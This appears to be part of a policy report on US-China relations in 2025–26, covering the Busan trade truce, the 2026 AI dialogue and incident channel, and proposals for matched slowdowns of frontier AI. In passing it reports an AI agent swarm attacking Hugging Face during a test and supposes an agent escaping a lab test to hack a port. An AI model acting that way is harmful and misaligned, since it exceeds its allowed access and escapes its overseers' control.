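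The Arms Control Association has proposed negotiations on a binding declaration on human control, along with operational practices to reduce the risks of AI. Making the Lima sentence legally binding would add little while its main terms remain undefined. It would help more to agree on practices, such as a rule that human analysts must confirm an attack using two independent kinds of sensor before a warning reaches the president. But to show that it followed such a rule, a government would have to reveal how its warning system works, and an enemy could use that information to deceive or disable the system.

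## The trade truce of 2025–26

Under the truce that Trump and Xi reached in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, the two governments suspended tariffs, export controls and port fees in matching pairs. Each acted under its own law and set a date on which its measures would return. The truce is the fullest recent example of reciprocal unilateral measures between the two countries, although negotiators had settled the pairs beforehand. In trade, each government can hurt the other within days and stop just as quickly. Neither could sensibly punish a breach of the Lima statement in kind, because that would mean giving an AI system control of its own nuclear weapons.

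### The escalation of 2025

Trump announced a 34% tariff on Chinese goods on 2 April 2025 and raised it to 84% six days later, as Thompson Coburn's *Reducing the 20% IEEPA-fentanyl tariffs on China to 10%* (2025) records. China retaliated, and the two sides then threatened each other with total rates of 145% and 125%. In May, negotiators in Geneva agreed to a 90-day truce and issued what the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures a Historic Trade Win* (2025) described as the first joint statement on trade with China in many years. Prothom Alo's *US, China extend tariff truce by 90 days* reported that Trump extended the truce by executive order in August and China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) issued a parallel pause early the next day.

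The dispute then spread from tariffs to export controls. The US Commerce Department keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive certain American goods. On 29 September it announced the Affiliates Rule, which extended these restrictions to any company at least half-owned by listed organisations. Caixin's *Export Rule That Roped in 20,000 Chinese Firms Suspended in U.S.-China Deal* (2025) puts the number of Chinese firms affected at 20,000.

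On 9 October China announced its broadest controls yet on rare earths, metals used in magnets, missiles and electric cars. They added five elements to China's list and covered foreign products made with Chinese rare earths. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes that the United States had long applied this kind of control to semiconductors. According to Jones Day (2025), China also adopted an affiliates rule of its own.

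That same month, the United States began charging port fees on Chinese-built and Chinese-operated ships, and China charged American ships in return. Washington also threatened a further 100% tariff. Officials worked out the terms of a truce in Kuala Lumpur in late October, days before the two presidents met.

### The matched suspensions

The table lists the main measures that each government suspended.

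| Suspended measure | Legal act | First expiry date | Later expiry date |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States:** extra 24% tariff on Chinese goods | Executive Order 14358 | 10 November 2026 | The Supreme Court overturned the tariff in 2026 |
| **United States:** Affiliates Rule | Commerce Department final rule | 9 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| **United States:** port fees, and duties on Chinese cranes | US Trade Representative's notice under Section 301 | 9 November 2026 | 9 January 2027 |
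| **China:** extra 24% tariff on American goods | Announcement by the State Council's tariff commission | 10 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| **China:** export controls of October 2025 | MOFCOM's suspension of six announcements | 10 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| **China:** port fees and a shipping investigation | Transport Ministry announcement | 10 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| **China:** trade restrictions on 27 American entities | MOFCOM decisions | November 2026 | January 2027 |

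Section 301, a part of American trade law, lets the government penalise unfair foreign practices. China had banned exports of goods with military uses to 16 of the 27 entities, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). It had barred the other 11 from trading with China or making new investments there.

The United States also halved a 20% tariff that Trump had imposed over fentanyl, a synthetic opioid whose ingredients often come from China. EY (2025) notes that he kept the right to change this order if China failed to control the chemicals.

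Each government left other restrictions in force. China still required case-by-case licences for seven rare earths it had controlled since April 2025, including two critical for high-performance magnets. The United States still restricted sales of advanced AI chips.

### Why the expiry dates mattered

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) removed the Affiliates Rule from the Commerce Department's regulations for a year. It also scheduled the same provisions to return on 10 November 2026 for a period "extending indefinitely". The restriction would therefore return if officials did nothing, and Washington would not have to accuse China of anything.

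China's tariff suspension worked in a similar way, so each government gave the other relief while keeping its leverage and the ability to restore its measures unilaterally. A temporary suspension is also easier to defend at home than a repeal, because officials can say they have conceded nothing permanent.

In his tariff order, *Modifying Reciprocal Tariff Rates Consistent With the Economic and Trade Arrangement* (2025), Trump told the treasury secretary and the trade representative to report on China's performance. He reserved the power to modify the order before the expiry date if China failed to implement its commitments.

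The governments were also careful about the order of their steps. MOFCOM said that China would suspend its port measures once the American suspension took effect, so China ran little risk of moving alone. Xinhua's *China says U.S. pause on 50-percent ownership rule is important step* (2025) reported that, after the Affiliates Rule lapsed, MOFCOM publicly called the pause an important step in implementing the deal. The negotiators had agreed which measures belonged together, which addressed Schelling's worry that a rival might not notice the condition attached to a unilateral step.

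This flexibility left businesses uncertain. Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to extend the truce, but by 28 October the Commerce Department had still not published an extension of the Affiliates Rule's suspension, according to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) appeared on 9 November, the last day of the original suspension. The trade representative did ask for public comments before extending the pause on port fees. Holland & Knight's *USTR Extends Section 301 Maritime Fee, Cargo Handling Equipment Duty Suspension* (2026) counts about 60, some from opponents of the extension who thought the fees would encourage investment in American shipbuilding.

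A government can also lose a measure it is holding in reserve. In 2026, the Supreme Court overturned Trump's emergency tariffs, including the one he had suspended in exchange for China suspending its own. China extended its suspension anyway. However, The Business Times' *China extends pause on 24% US tariffs to January, keeps 10% rate* reported that Beijing was watching American plans to replace the overturned tariffs with Section 301 duties and had warned that it might adjust its countermeasures.

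### Two accounts of the deal

The governments published separate accounts of what they had agreed. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) and a MOFCOM spokesperson's remarks both include the three main exchanges, on tariffs, export controls and port fees, but differ on much of the rest.

| Subject | White House | MOFCOM |
|---|---|---|
| Soybeans | China will buy at least 12 million tonnes in the last two months of 2025 and 25 million in each of the next three years | Consensus on "expanding agricultural product trade", with no figures |
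| Other farm and forest goods | China will resume buying sorghum and logs, and suspend its retaliatory tariffs on farm products | No specific promise |
| Rare-earth controls of October 2025 | China will suspend them; the summary says "effectively eliminate" | China will suspend them for a year and "study and refine specific plans" |
| Older mineral controls | China will issue general licences that amount to removing controls imposed since 2023 | No mention |
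| Fentanyl | China will stop shipping certain chemicals to North America and control others worldwide | "Anti-drug cooperation" |
| Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner | China will let its Chinese plants resume exports | "Individual cases involving relevant enterprises" |
| American chip companies | China will end its investigations of them | No specific promise |
| China's port measures | China will "remove" them and lift sanctions on shipping companies | China will suspend its countermeasures for a year |
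| TikTok | No mention | China will "properly resolve" the issues with the United States |
| Investment | No mention | The United States made "positive commitments" |

MOFCOM also said that the tariff relief covered goods from Hong Kong and Macao and that both sides had confirmed the results of earlier talks in Madrid.

The American and Chinese accounts differ most on rare earths. In the American account, China was giving up its controls, while in the Chinese account it was pausing them to improve them. The American documents also give different end dates for China's process for exempting American goods from tariffs. The fact sheet gives 31 December 2026, while Trump's order gives 10 November and lists 31 December as the date the suspension of the farm tariffs expires.

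That November, a reporter asked MOFCOM for details on soybeans and the date the two countries would sign a formal agreement. MOFCOM (2025) referred to its earlier statement and gave neither. Beijing may have wanted to avoid publishing a purchase quota that looked like tribute. The omission also meant China could miss the target without contradicting its public statements.

### Performance in 2026

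China nonetheless seems to have bought the soybeans. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was meeting the 25-million-tonne requirement but lagging on a pledge to buy $17 billion of other American farm goods, according to ChinaTechNews' *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026). The $17 billion pledge appears to have come later, since the Busan fact sheet doesn't include that figure. Bessent had little reason to overstate China's compliance, so his statement on soybeans is fairly good evidence. The soybean case also suggests that a promise can work without appearing in both governments' accounts if the side that wants it can count deliveries and punish a shortfall.

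American officials also complained that deliveries of rare earths were falling short. This complaint is harder to judge from outside, because China still licensed seven elements case by case. It could slow exports without restoring any measure it had suspended, and a delay might be deliberate pressure or ordinary bureaucracy. General licences would have removed most of the doubt, but the promise to issue them appears only in the American account. In early November Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the trade representative, raised the matter by video with Vice-Premier He Lifeng. Greer's office said China needed to take "concrete actions" on minerals and farm purchases.

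Washington extended the truce despite these complaints, but only until January. Negotiators met in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September, and Trump and Xi agreed to the two extra months at their summit. The Chinese tariff commission timed its extension to begin at 1.01 pm in Beijing on 10 November, or 12.01 am in Washington, when Trump's original order expired.

The truce also survived a new dispute over technology. On 24 November, while Washington was tightening its restrictions on AI chips, China extended a separate suspension of its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, according to Freedom Bunker's *Beijing Halts Critical Minerals Ban To Avoid US Escalation* (2026). Beijing warned of countermeasures if Washington went ahead with the chip restrictions, but kept the mineral ban suspended, at least until January.

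Besides suspending threats, the two governments have started to negotiate tariff cuts. After their summit in Beijing in May 2026, they set up a Board of Trade to settle cuts on $30 billion of non-sensitive goods in each direction. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that a similar Board of Investment would deal with market access for American companies and predictability for Chinese ones. The Board of Trade first met on 13 November, by video, and its working group on agriculture planned to meet soon for the first time, as Ng reported. Trump was asking for more farm purchases just after his party had lost seats in the midterm elections, including in farming states.

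### Did the truce reward coercion?

Bloomberg Law's *US Formally Delays Affiliates Rule for One Year in US-China Pact* (2025) called the suspension of the Affiliates Rule one of the Trump administration's key concessions. The rule was a security measure meant to stop blacklisted companies from buying American technology through businesses they owned. Washington suspended it after China threatened the supply of minerals that American factories and weapons makers need. In return, China paused controls it had announced only three weeks before Busan. Beijing could reasonably conclude that a new threat had won relief from an American security rule, and that it should keep the threat available.

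Beijing has much the same complaint. The Affiliates Rule was only ten days old when China announced its controls, and China promised to buy soybeans and restrict chemicals partly to escape tariffs that Trump had introduced that year. Both complaints seem right, because each government had recently created a measure that hurt the other and then received something for suspending it.

Osgood wanted states to keep conciliation separate from threats, and this truce consisted largely of suspended threats. It did end a dangerous escalation, since Bessent had said that the triple-digit tariffs of the spring amounted to a trade embargo. Each side also had a reason to keep its commitments, because the other could reinstate its measures. But bargaining by suspending threats encourages governments to invent measures that they can later trade away. In AI, a government might announce a riskier project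 than it wanted to win a concession for cancelling it.

### How far the lesson carries over to AI

Each government can read the other's tariff schedule and count the soybeans that arrive at its ports without inspectors or secret intelligence. They still disagreed about rare earths, where only China knew why a licence was late. A company's decisions about how to train and deploy an AI model are much harder to see than a late shipment, so similar disputes would probably be more common over AI.

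Tariffs are also quick to restore, and the damage from a rival's cheating is mostly lost sales. A country that loses a technological lead, however, may never regain it. If both countries agreed to suspend the training of more powerful models for a year, and one discovered after six months that the other had never stopped, the country that had complied could resume training the same day but could not recover the six months. The threat of tit-for-tat would therefore be a weak deterrent.

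Something similar happened in shipbuilding during the truce, without any cheating. The United States had introduced its port fees to counter China's dominance of the industry. While the fees were suspended, Chinese shipyards took 81.8% of new orders worldwide in the first nine months of 2026, according to Chinese government figures reported in The Maritime Executive's *Port Fees for Chinese-Built Ships and Shipping to be Delayed by USTR*. Washington can bring back the fees in January, but that will not cancel existing orders.

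Expiry dates would also affect a pause in AI training differently from the trade truce. If the truce lapses, tariffs and export controls return, which hurts companies in both countries and gives each government a reason to extend it. The end of a pause would instead let each country resume training that it wants to do. The approaching date would push the governments to renew the pause only if each feared the other's progress more than it valued its own. Otherwise, their companies could spend the final months preparing to start training the moment the pause ended.

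## What Washington and Beijing said about AI in 2026

Under the trade truce, each government wrote its commitments into legal acts with expiry dates. Their 2026 commitments on AI have no comparable legal basis. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November, but they do not appear to have issued a joint text on it. The record consists of fact sheets, readouts, press briefings and television interviews. Since September the Trump administration has called the technology "super intelligence" (SI), while Chinese officials still say "artificial intelligence".

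| Commitment | Who stated it, and where | Words | Did the other government confirm it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold government talks on AI | Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, briefing of 19 May | The leaders "agreed to hold dialogue between the two governments" | Yes, in September |
| Set up a standing dialogue | White House fact sheet, 25 September; Chinese list of outcomes, 26 September | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue"; "AI Dialogue" | Yes |
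| Set up a channel for incidents | The same two documents | "a bilateral communication channel" | Yes |
| Use the term "super intelligence" | White House fact sheet, 25 September | The leaders agreed to use SI rather than AI | No; China "respects their choice of the term" |
| Share methods of testing models | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, speech of 10 November | "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models" | Not in the Chinese readout from Shenzhen |
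| Keep AI under human control | Xi, in the Chinese readout of 19 November | "ensure that AI always remains under human control" | Not in those words; Bessent had spoken of keeping "human judgment firmly in command" |
| Keep humans involved in military decisions | Bessent, on CNBC, 20 November | "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" | Not in the Chinese readout |
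| Set limits together | Trump, press conference of 20 November | "joint guardrails" | Not in the Chinese readout |

### Beijing announces a dialogue

The White House announced in its fact sheet on the May summit that the two countries would build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", and it promoted deals for American workers, farmers and industry. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two governments' readouts and concluded that Washington and Beijing meant different things by stability. She called the result "a mutually useful ambiguity", which let Washington promote the deals while Beijing promoted a doctrine.

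On 19 May, the Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun told reporters that Trump and Xi had agreed on talks about AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The news blog of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, noted that the White House had not confirmed this. When Fox News asked Trump whether the two countries had agreed on guardrails for AI, he said only that they had talked about it.

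More often, Washington announces a Chinese promise that Beijing does not mention. Guo had an obvious reason to speak first. He described China and the United States as the "two leading AI powers" and said they needed to work together on governing the technology. A dialogue on those terms gives Beijing recognition as an equal without restricting any Chinese company.

The Trump administration acted on Guo's claim, which made it a shared commitment. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) cited a Reuters report that the two governments were planning their first AI talks since Trump's return to office. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) thought it remarkable that they had gone more than two years without such talks, given how fast AI was developing and the growing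 number of incidents.

In 2026 the officials negotiating tariffs took over the AI talks from those who had led the Geneva round in 2024. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed AI in New York on 20 September, during a round of trade talks. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers their AI discussion in one sentence. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* argues that the Americans had treated the Geneva round as a specialised channel for managing risks, while China saw it more as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like past climate talks.

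This arrangement made it easy to start, because the two men already met regularly. But neither commands soldiers or supervises AI laboratories, so they would need other officials to carry out most of what they might agree on.

### The two lists of September

Trump's remarks were a poor guide to what happened at the September summit. Beforehand, he wrote that SI would be a big topic, that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", and that China agreed, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). After the talks, he told reporters that China wanted to stop American progress because the United States was far ahead, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. Xi had said neither of these things in public. At the White House on 24 September, he called for AI to develop "always under human control".

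The written accounts are much more informative. The White House published its fact sheet shortly before midnight on 25 September, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) appeared about ten hours later. AI is the seventh of the eight items in the Xinhua account.

ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' passages on AI. They contain the same three sentences in the same order: the two countries have a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", they expect the next exchange around November, and they will set up a channel for incidents. Officials must have agreed on this wording in advance, as they had on cyber theft in 2015. Each government put its own country's name first and used its own term for the technology. The passages also differ in two small ways. In the American version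 the countries "established" the dialogue, while in the Chinese version they agree on its establishment. The White House expected the next exchange "by November 2026", and China expected it "in November 2026". Both called it the "next" exchange, presumably because they counted the New York talks as the first.

The promises are modest. A government could keep the first by sending officials to a meeting and listening politely.

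#### An agreed term that only one side uses

According to the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the name "artificial intelligence" undervalued the technology and that he hoped other countries would adopt "super intelligence". Three days later the White House announced that he and Xi had agreed to use the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Trump himself wrote only that Xi "seemed to like" the name.

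China's list says "AI" throughout. When a reporter asked about the difference, the Foreign Ministry replied that China took the American position seriously and "respects their choice of the term", according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). AFP's *China says it ‘respects’ Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ switch from AI* noted that Beijing had neither confirmed nor denied Trump's description of the talks. But the ministry also recommended more discussion "to seek consensus", which suggests it did not think the two countries had reached one.

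Beijing's reply works much like the word "acknowledges" in the Shanghai Communiqué. Beijing avoided contradicting Trump the day after the summit and did not change its own documents.

The disagreement over the name probably does not affect what the dialogue covers. Many researchers use "superintelligence" only for a future system far more capable than people, but the White House announced on 29 September that Trump had signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", so the two should mean the same thing in American documents. The disagreement is still a useful test of the White House's reliability, because anyone can check which term China uses. The White House recorded as an agreement something that China had, at most, politely tolerated, so its other claims about what Xi accepted deserve some caution, especially those that outsiders cannot check.

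#### The incident channel

Both governments published their decision to create an incident channel, so neither can easily deny it later. Yet neither list specifies who will run the channel, what counts as an incident, or whether a government must report one. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, raised the same questions the morning after the fact sheet appeared. By contrast, the US–Soviet hotline agreement of June 1963 was a joint text with an annex that specified the equipment at each end, the route of the cable and a back-up radio link.

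Bessent gave more detail in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations on 10 November. According to The Straits Times, he described a direct channel through which the two governments would alert each other to serious incidents. The published sentences do not mention alerts or the seriousness of incidents.

If an AI agent escaped from a Chinese company's test and broke into an American port's computers, Beijing should, by Bessent's account, warn Washington. But if only the published sentence counts, Beijing has agreed that there should be a channel for discussing such incidents, and it could stay silent without breaking its word. Beijing might also not know about the escape, because neither list mentions a duty for companies to tell their governments.

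The channel was not yet working in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), which cites Reuters. Senior officials were contacting each other directly instead. Two months is not a long delay for a new government system, and the published text set no deadline that either side could accuse the other of missing.

The two governments chose a firmer form of agreement for their armed forces. According to China's list, the two militaries will conclude a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication "as soon as possible". Such a memorandum would normally be a joint text. Officers need agreed procedures for when their ships and aircraft meet at sea. An AI incident could also develop within minutes, which is a good argument for writing down who calls whom.

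### Chip restrictions before the Shenzhen summit

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met again, the US Commerce Department issued a rule to restrict Chinese access to advanced AI chips outside China. (Tseng (2026), in *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*, dates it to 15 November.) Export controls had long kept the most powerful American chips out of China, but Chinese companies could still train models by renting time on those chips in data centres abroad. The new rule was meant to prevent this. It took effect on 19 November, the day of the summit, according to the news analysis *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026).

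Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected. Beijing had suspended talks over Taiwan in 2024, but this time it suspended none, and Xi still raised AI safety with Trump. He had reasons to go ahead: he was the host, the trade truce would soon need another extension, and Washington wanted nothing from him in the AI talks badly enough for a suspension to hurt.

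The chip rule was unilateral but, unlike the trade truce, not reciprocal. Washington does not seem to have offered to lift it in return for any Chinese step on AI safety. It kept the two subjects separate, and Bessent defended this in his CNBC interview on 20 November. He argued that the United States had to stay ahead, that its laboratories were the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and that none of this affected a rule about human involvement in military operations. He also said the H200, Nvidia's second-tier chip, was the most advanced chip Chinese buyers could get with a licence, and that they had ordered few, according to The Straits Times.

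Meanwhile, the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November with nine other countries, including Japan, South Korea, India and the United Kingdom. The signatories promised to protect the technology and infrastructure that AI depends on from "hostile actors", but did not name China. The next day, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning objected to "exclusive groupings", much as Xi had in his Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023.

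The State Department used "SI", Trump's new name for AI, in the San Francisco Declaration, and a footnote records that some of the US partners that signed the declaration call the technology artificial intelligence. A similar footnote could have resolved the difference in a joint text with China, so the name alone does not explain why the two governments avoided writing one.

### What the leaders said in Shenzhen

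The Chinese government's readout of the bilateral meeting on 19 November contains one sentence on AI. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. The readout records Trump's remarks on Taiwan and on relations in general, but none on AI. This is weaker than the Lima readouts of 2024, in which both governments attributed the principle of human control over nuclear weapons to both leaders.

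Trump took several positions within a few days. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" super intelligence, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported, though he added that "we have to watch it". He then told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". At a White House press conference on 20 November, he announced that the two countries would put in place "joint guardrails". He may have meant to reject worldwide rules while accepting a few that he and Xi could agree on, but he did not explain the difference or describe any guardrails. At the same press conference, he indicated that limits on chip exports would stay, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum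 in ties* (2026).

#### Bessent's claim about military AI

Bessent made the most specific claim of the year in his CNBC interview. If it is accurate, the two countries have gone well beyond the Lima statements, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But within a few sentences he gave both a broad version of the rule, that humans should always take part in "any military decisions that SI makes", and a narrow one, that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".

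The difference between the broad and narrow rules matters in practice. Some warships can shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because a sailor could not react in time. An AI system that did this alone would break the broad rule but probably not the narrow one, since intercepting a missile is hardly a major military action. If an officer launched several hundred drones and software then selected whom to kill, the operation could also pass Bessent's narrow test, because a human was involved in launching it.

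Neither government seems to have put the commitment in writing. VOA reported on 24 November that the commitment did not appear in any written statement after the talks. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) notes that the White House did not answer The Epoch Times' request for further comment before publication. The closest thing to an official text is an X post by Rapid Response 47, a White House account, that transcribed a sentence from the interview. American law required nothing more for a non-binding oral understanding.

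It is unclear whether Xi agreed to the principle, but he had no obvious reason to refuse. A Chinese white paper of November 2025 had already called for weapons systems to remain under human control, and a general principle without definitions would not have committed him to anything specific. The principle's absence from the Chinese readout is only weak evidence that he did not agree, because Beijing also left out the trade truce, rare earths and chip controls. However, Beijing did publish the nuclear principle in 2024, after the two sides had settled the wording.

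Bessent also had a reason to play up the meeting, because Trump's trip had produced few other visible achievements. He presented the understanding as one of the main ones. Most likely, Xi repeated his usual line on human control, perhaps with some reference to weapons, Trump agreed with it, and Bessent described the exchange as a rule. If so, the two leaders did agree on a principle, but Beijing made no commitment that Washington could later hold it to.

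The American half of the claim is better supported, because a cabinet member publicly stated his own president's position, and Chinese diplomats could quote it. On 30 September Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. If that command fields weapons that choose targets without human involvement, Beijing can ask how this fits with what Trump accepted in Shenzhen. Washington could not press Beijing as hard on the same point, because no Chinese official has publicly confirmed the rule.

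Kitsch Liao, an analyst at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that he agreed with the principle but that it needed clear limits on which decisions must stay in human hands. He noted that China's military wants AI to act faster than an opponent. In June Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills to preserve human accountability and judgment as the US military adopts AI. Neither has passed. They would restrict only the United States, but they would at least put the American commitment in writing.

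#### Has the dialogue met?

According to the Chinese list, the next session of the AI dialogue was due in November. Bessent said before the trip that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, and that the two sides would use the APEC talks to work on warnings and on ways to test models. Afterwards, neither the Chinese readout nor the reports of his and Trump's remarks mentioned a session, so it is unclear whether one took place.

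The question is hard to settle because in September both governments promised an "exchange", which could mean a conference of specialists or a conversation between two leaders over lunch. If the AI discussion at the New York trade talks counted as one exchange, either government could claim that the summit in Shenzhen was another.

### The Declaration toward Peace

A few hours after Xi's meeting with Trump, Xinhua published the "China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace", which looked like a joint text. It also covered a meeting with Vladimir Putin, and it did not mention AI. In its four points, the three leaders committed themselves to reforming the United Nations, planned to increase supplies of refined petroleum, and agreed that the International Criminal Court must not abuse its jurisdiction. They also reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought"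 and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks.

The last point would have been an obvious place for the Lima principle. It may have been missing because Russia had taken no part in the Lima statements, or because Trump did not want anything resembling an international rule on AI. The leaders instead used a sentence that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had issued in 1985 and all five recognised nuclear-weapon states had repeated in January 2022, so three governments with little time could accept it without negotiating.

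It is uncertain whether Washington also issued the declaration. On the day of the summit, it was unclear whether the text was a joint statement or a separate Chinese release, according to HotNews' *Ce prevede „declarația de pace” în patru puncte difuzată de China*, a Romanian report that cites The Guardian. Two days later, *As Trump basks in summit pomp* treated it as a joint declaration of all three leaders. The wording fits that description because it attributes statements to each leader by name and to all three countries together. But if only China published it, the Trump administration could later play down a passage it disliked, and would have less to explain than Reagan's officials did when they played down the Chinese reading of the 1982 communiqué.

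The document has not settled much either. Global Times soon published the usual Chinese objection to three-way arms negotiations, that China's arsenal is too small for them to be fair. Beijing had agreed only to a dialogue on nuclear risks, not to a negotiation on arms.

How demanding the result was did not depend on whether the governments issued a joint text or separate accounts. The Declaration toward Peace, which is probably a joint text, requires very little of anyone, while the incident channel rests on two separate lists and would require substantial work if the governments built it properly.

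### Agreement on talking, separate accounts of everything else

Only the dialogue and the incident channel, both arrangements for talking, clearly appear as commitments in both governments' written records. Statements by American officials are the source for the measures that would restrict governments or companies, such as human involvement in military operations, joint guardrails and the testing of models before release. None of these measures would slow AI development, as Trump accused China of wanting to do in September.

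Separate accounts left each leader freer than a joint text would have. Trump could reject international regulation to one audience and promise guardrails to another, because no joint text committed him to one position. Xi could present himself as the leader who had urged human control without adopting American terms or an American definition of military AI. The two governments could also keep discussing AI safety in the same week as a new chip rule, though the rule might well have stopped the drafting of a joint text. Analysts whom CBS News cited after the September summit thought it had produced no major breakthrough, but that the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

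This freedom was also useful because the two sides disagree about what they are doing. *As Trump basks in summit pomp* quotes Kuo Yu-jen, a scholar in Taiwan, who thought the year's meetings had achieved Beijing's aim of dragging things out and continuing to talk. If he is right, a dialogue without definitions or deadlines suits China well. It also suits an American administration that does not want rules for its own companies. It works badly for those who would have to act in an emergency, such as an official in Washington who sees a Chinese AI system attacking a hospital network and has to decide whether it is an accident.

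Beijing could easily remove much of the doubt about the military commitment. Guo announced the May dialogue in a few sentences at a routine briefing, and the Foreign Ministry could confirm or correct Bessent's rule the same way. Trump and Xi will probably meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. A sentence in both readouts, using the same words for "human" and "military", would clarify the commitment more than another interview would.

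## Reciprocal steps proposed for frontier AI

In 2026 the US and Chinese governments agreed to talk about AI and to set up a channel for incidents, but neither seems to have offered to restrain its own companies if the other did the same. Such offers have come mainly from American AI companies, their employees and academics, who cannot commit either government.

### Who has proposed matched restraint

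In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*). They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They wrote that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, which Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared to the prisoner's dilemma. Dean Ball, a signatory who works for OpenAI, thought the United States and China would be enough to begin with.

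Six weeks later Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for an actual slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors (recursive self-improvement), and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them with employee-level access, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic promised to admit evaluators regardless of what its rivals did.

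Amodei imagined four levels of coordination with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. But he wanted any American slowdown to be "limited by the lead" over China, a phrase Shultz (2026) quotes critically in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*. If American companies were six months ahead and worked at half speed while Chinese companies stayed at full speed, the lead would last a year. American companies could therefore begin without China, but they could slow down for longer if China joined. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still wanted Washington to keep its export controls while it pursued coordination.

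The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein made a more clearly conditional proposal. Their earlier *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) argued that China's progress made collaboration more rational than racing. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argued that Beijing would never accept a deal that left it permanently in second place. They wanted Washington to use the threat of throttling China's AI development to get both countries to slow down.

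Other researchers want a negotiated agreement. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research. Verification is central to their plan because the parties would not trust each other. Bill Bishop's *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal*, drafted with the help of an AI model, is narrower. He suggests quarterly meetings, notification of incidents and limited understandings on risks that threaten both countries, while the two continue to compete.

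At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, leading Chinese and Western researchers proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, or carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. They did not suggest how one country might observe these limits first and wait for the other to follow.

### Objections in Washington and Beijing

Within three days of Amodei's essay, Trump called fear of AI a "hoax", according to The New Indian Express. He also said that whoever won at AI would win outright, and repeated this claim about "SI" at his 20 November press conference, Global Times (2026) reported. A president who believes this has little reason to accept any agreement that the other side might secretly break.

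David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, argued that the leading companies did not need permission to slow down, and that the risk of lawsuits already gave them a reason to be careful. He had a point about permission, but a company that slowed down alone would have no assurance that its rivals would follow. Lawsuits also come after the damage, and Hugging Face was an outside victim rather than a customer who could have chosen a safer product.

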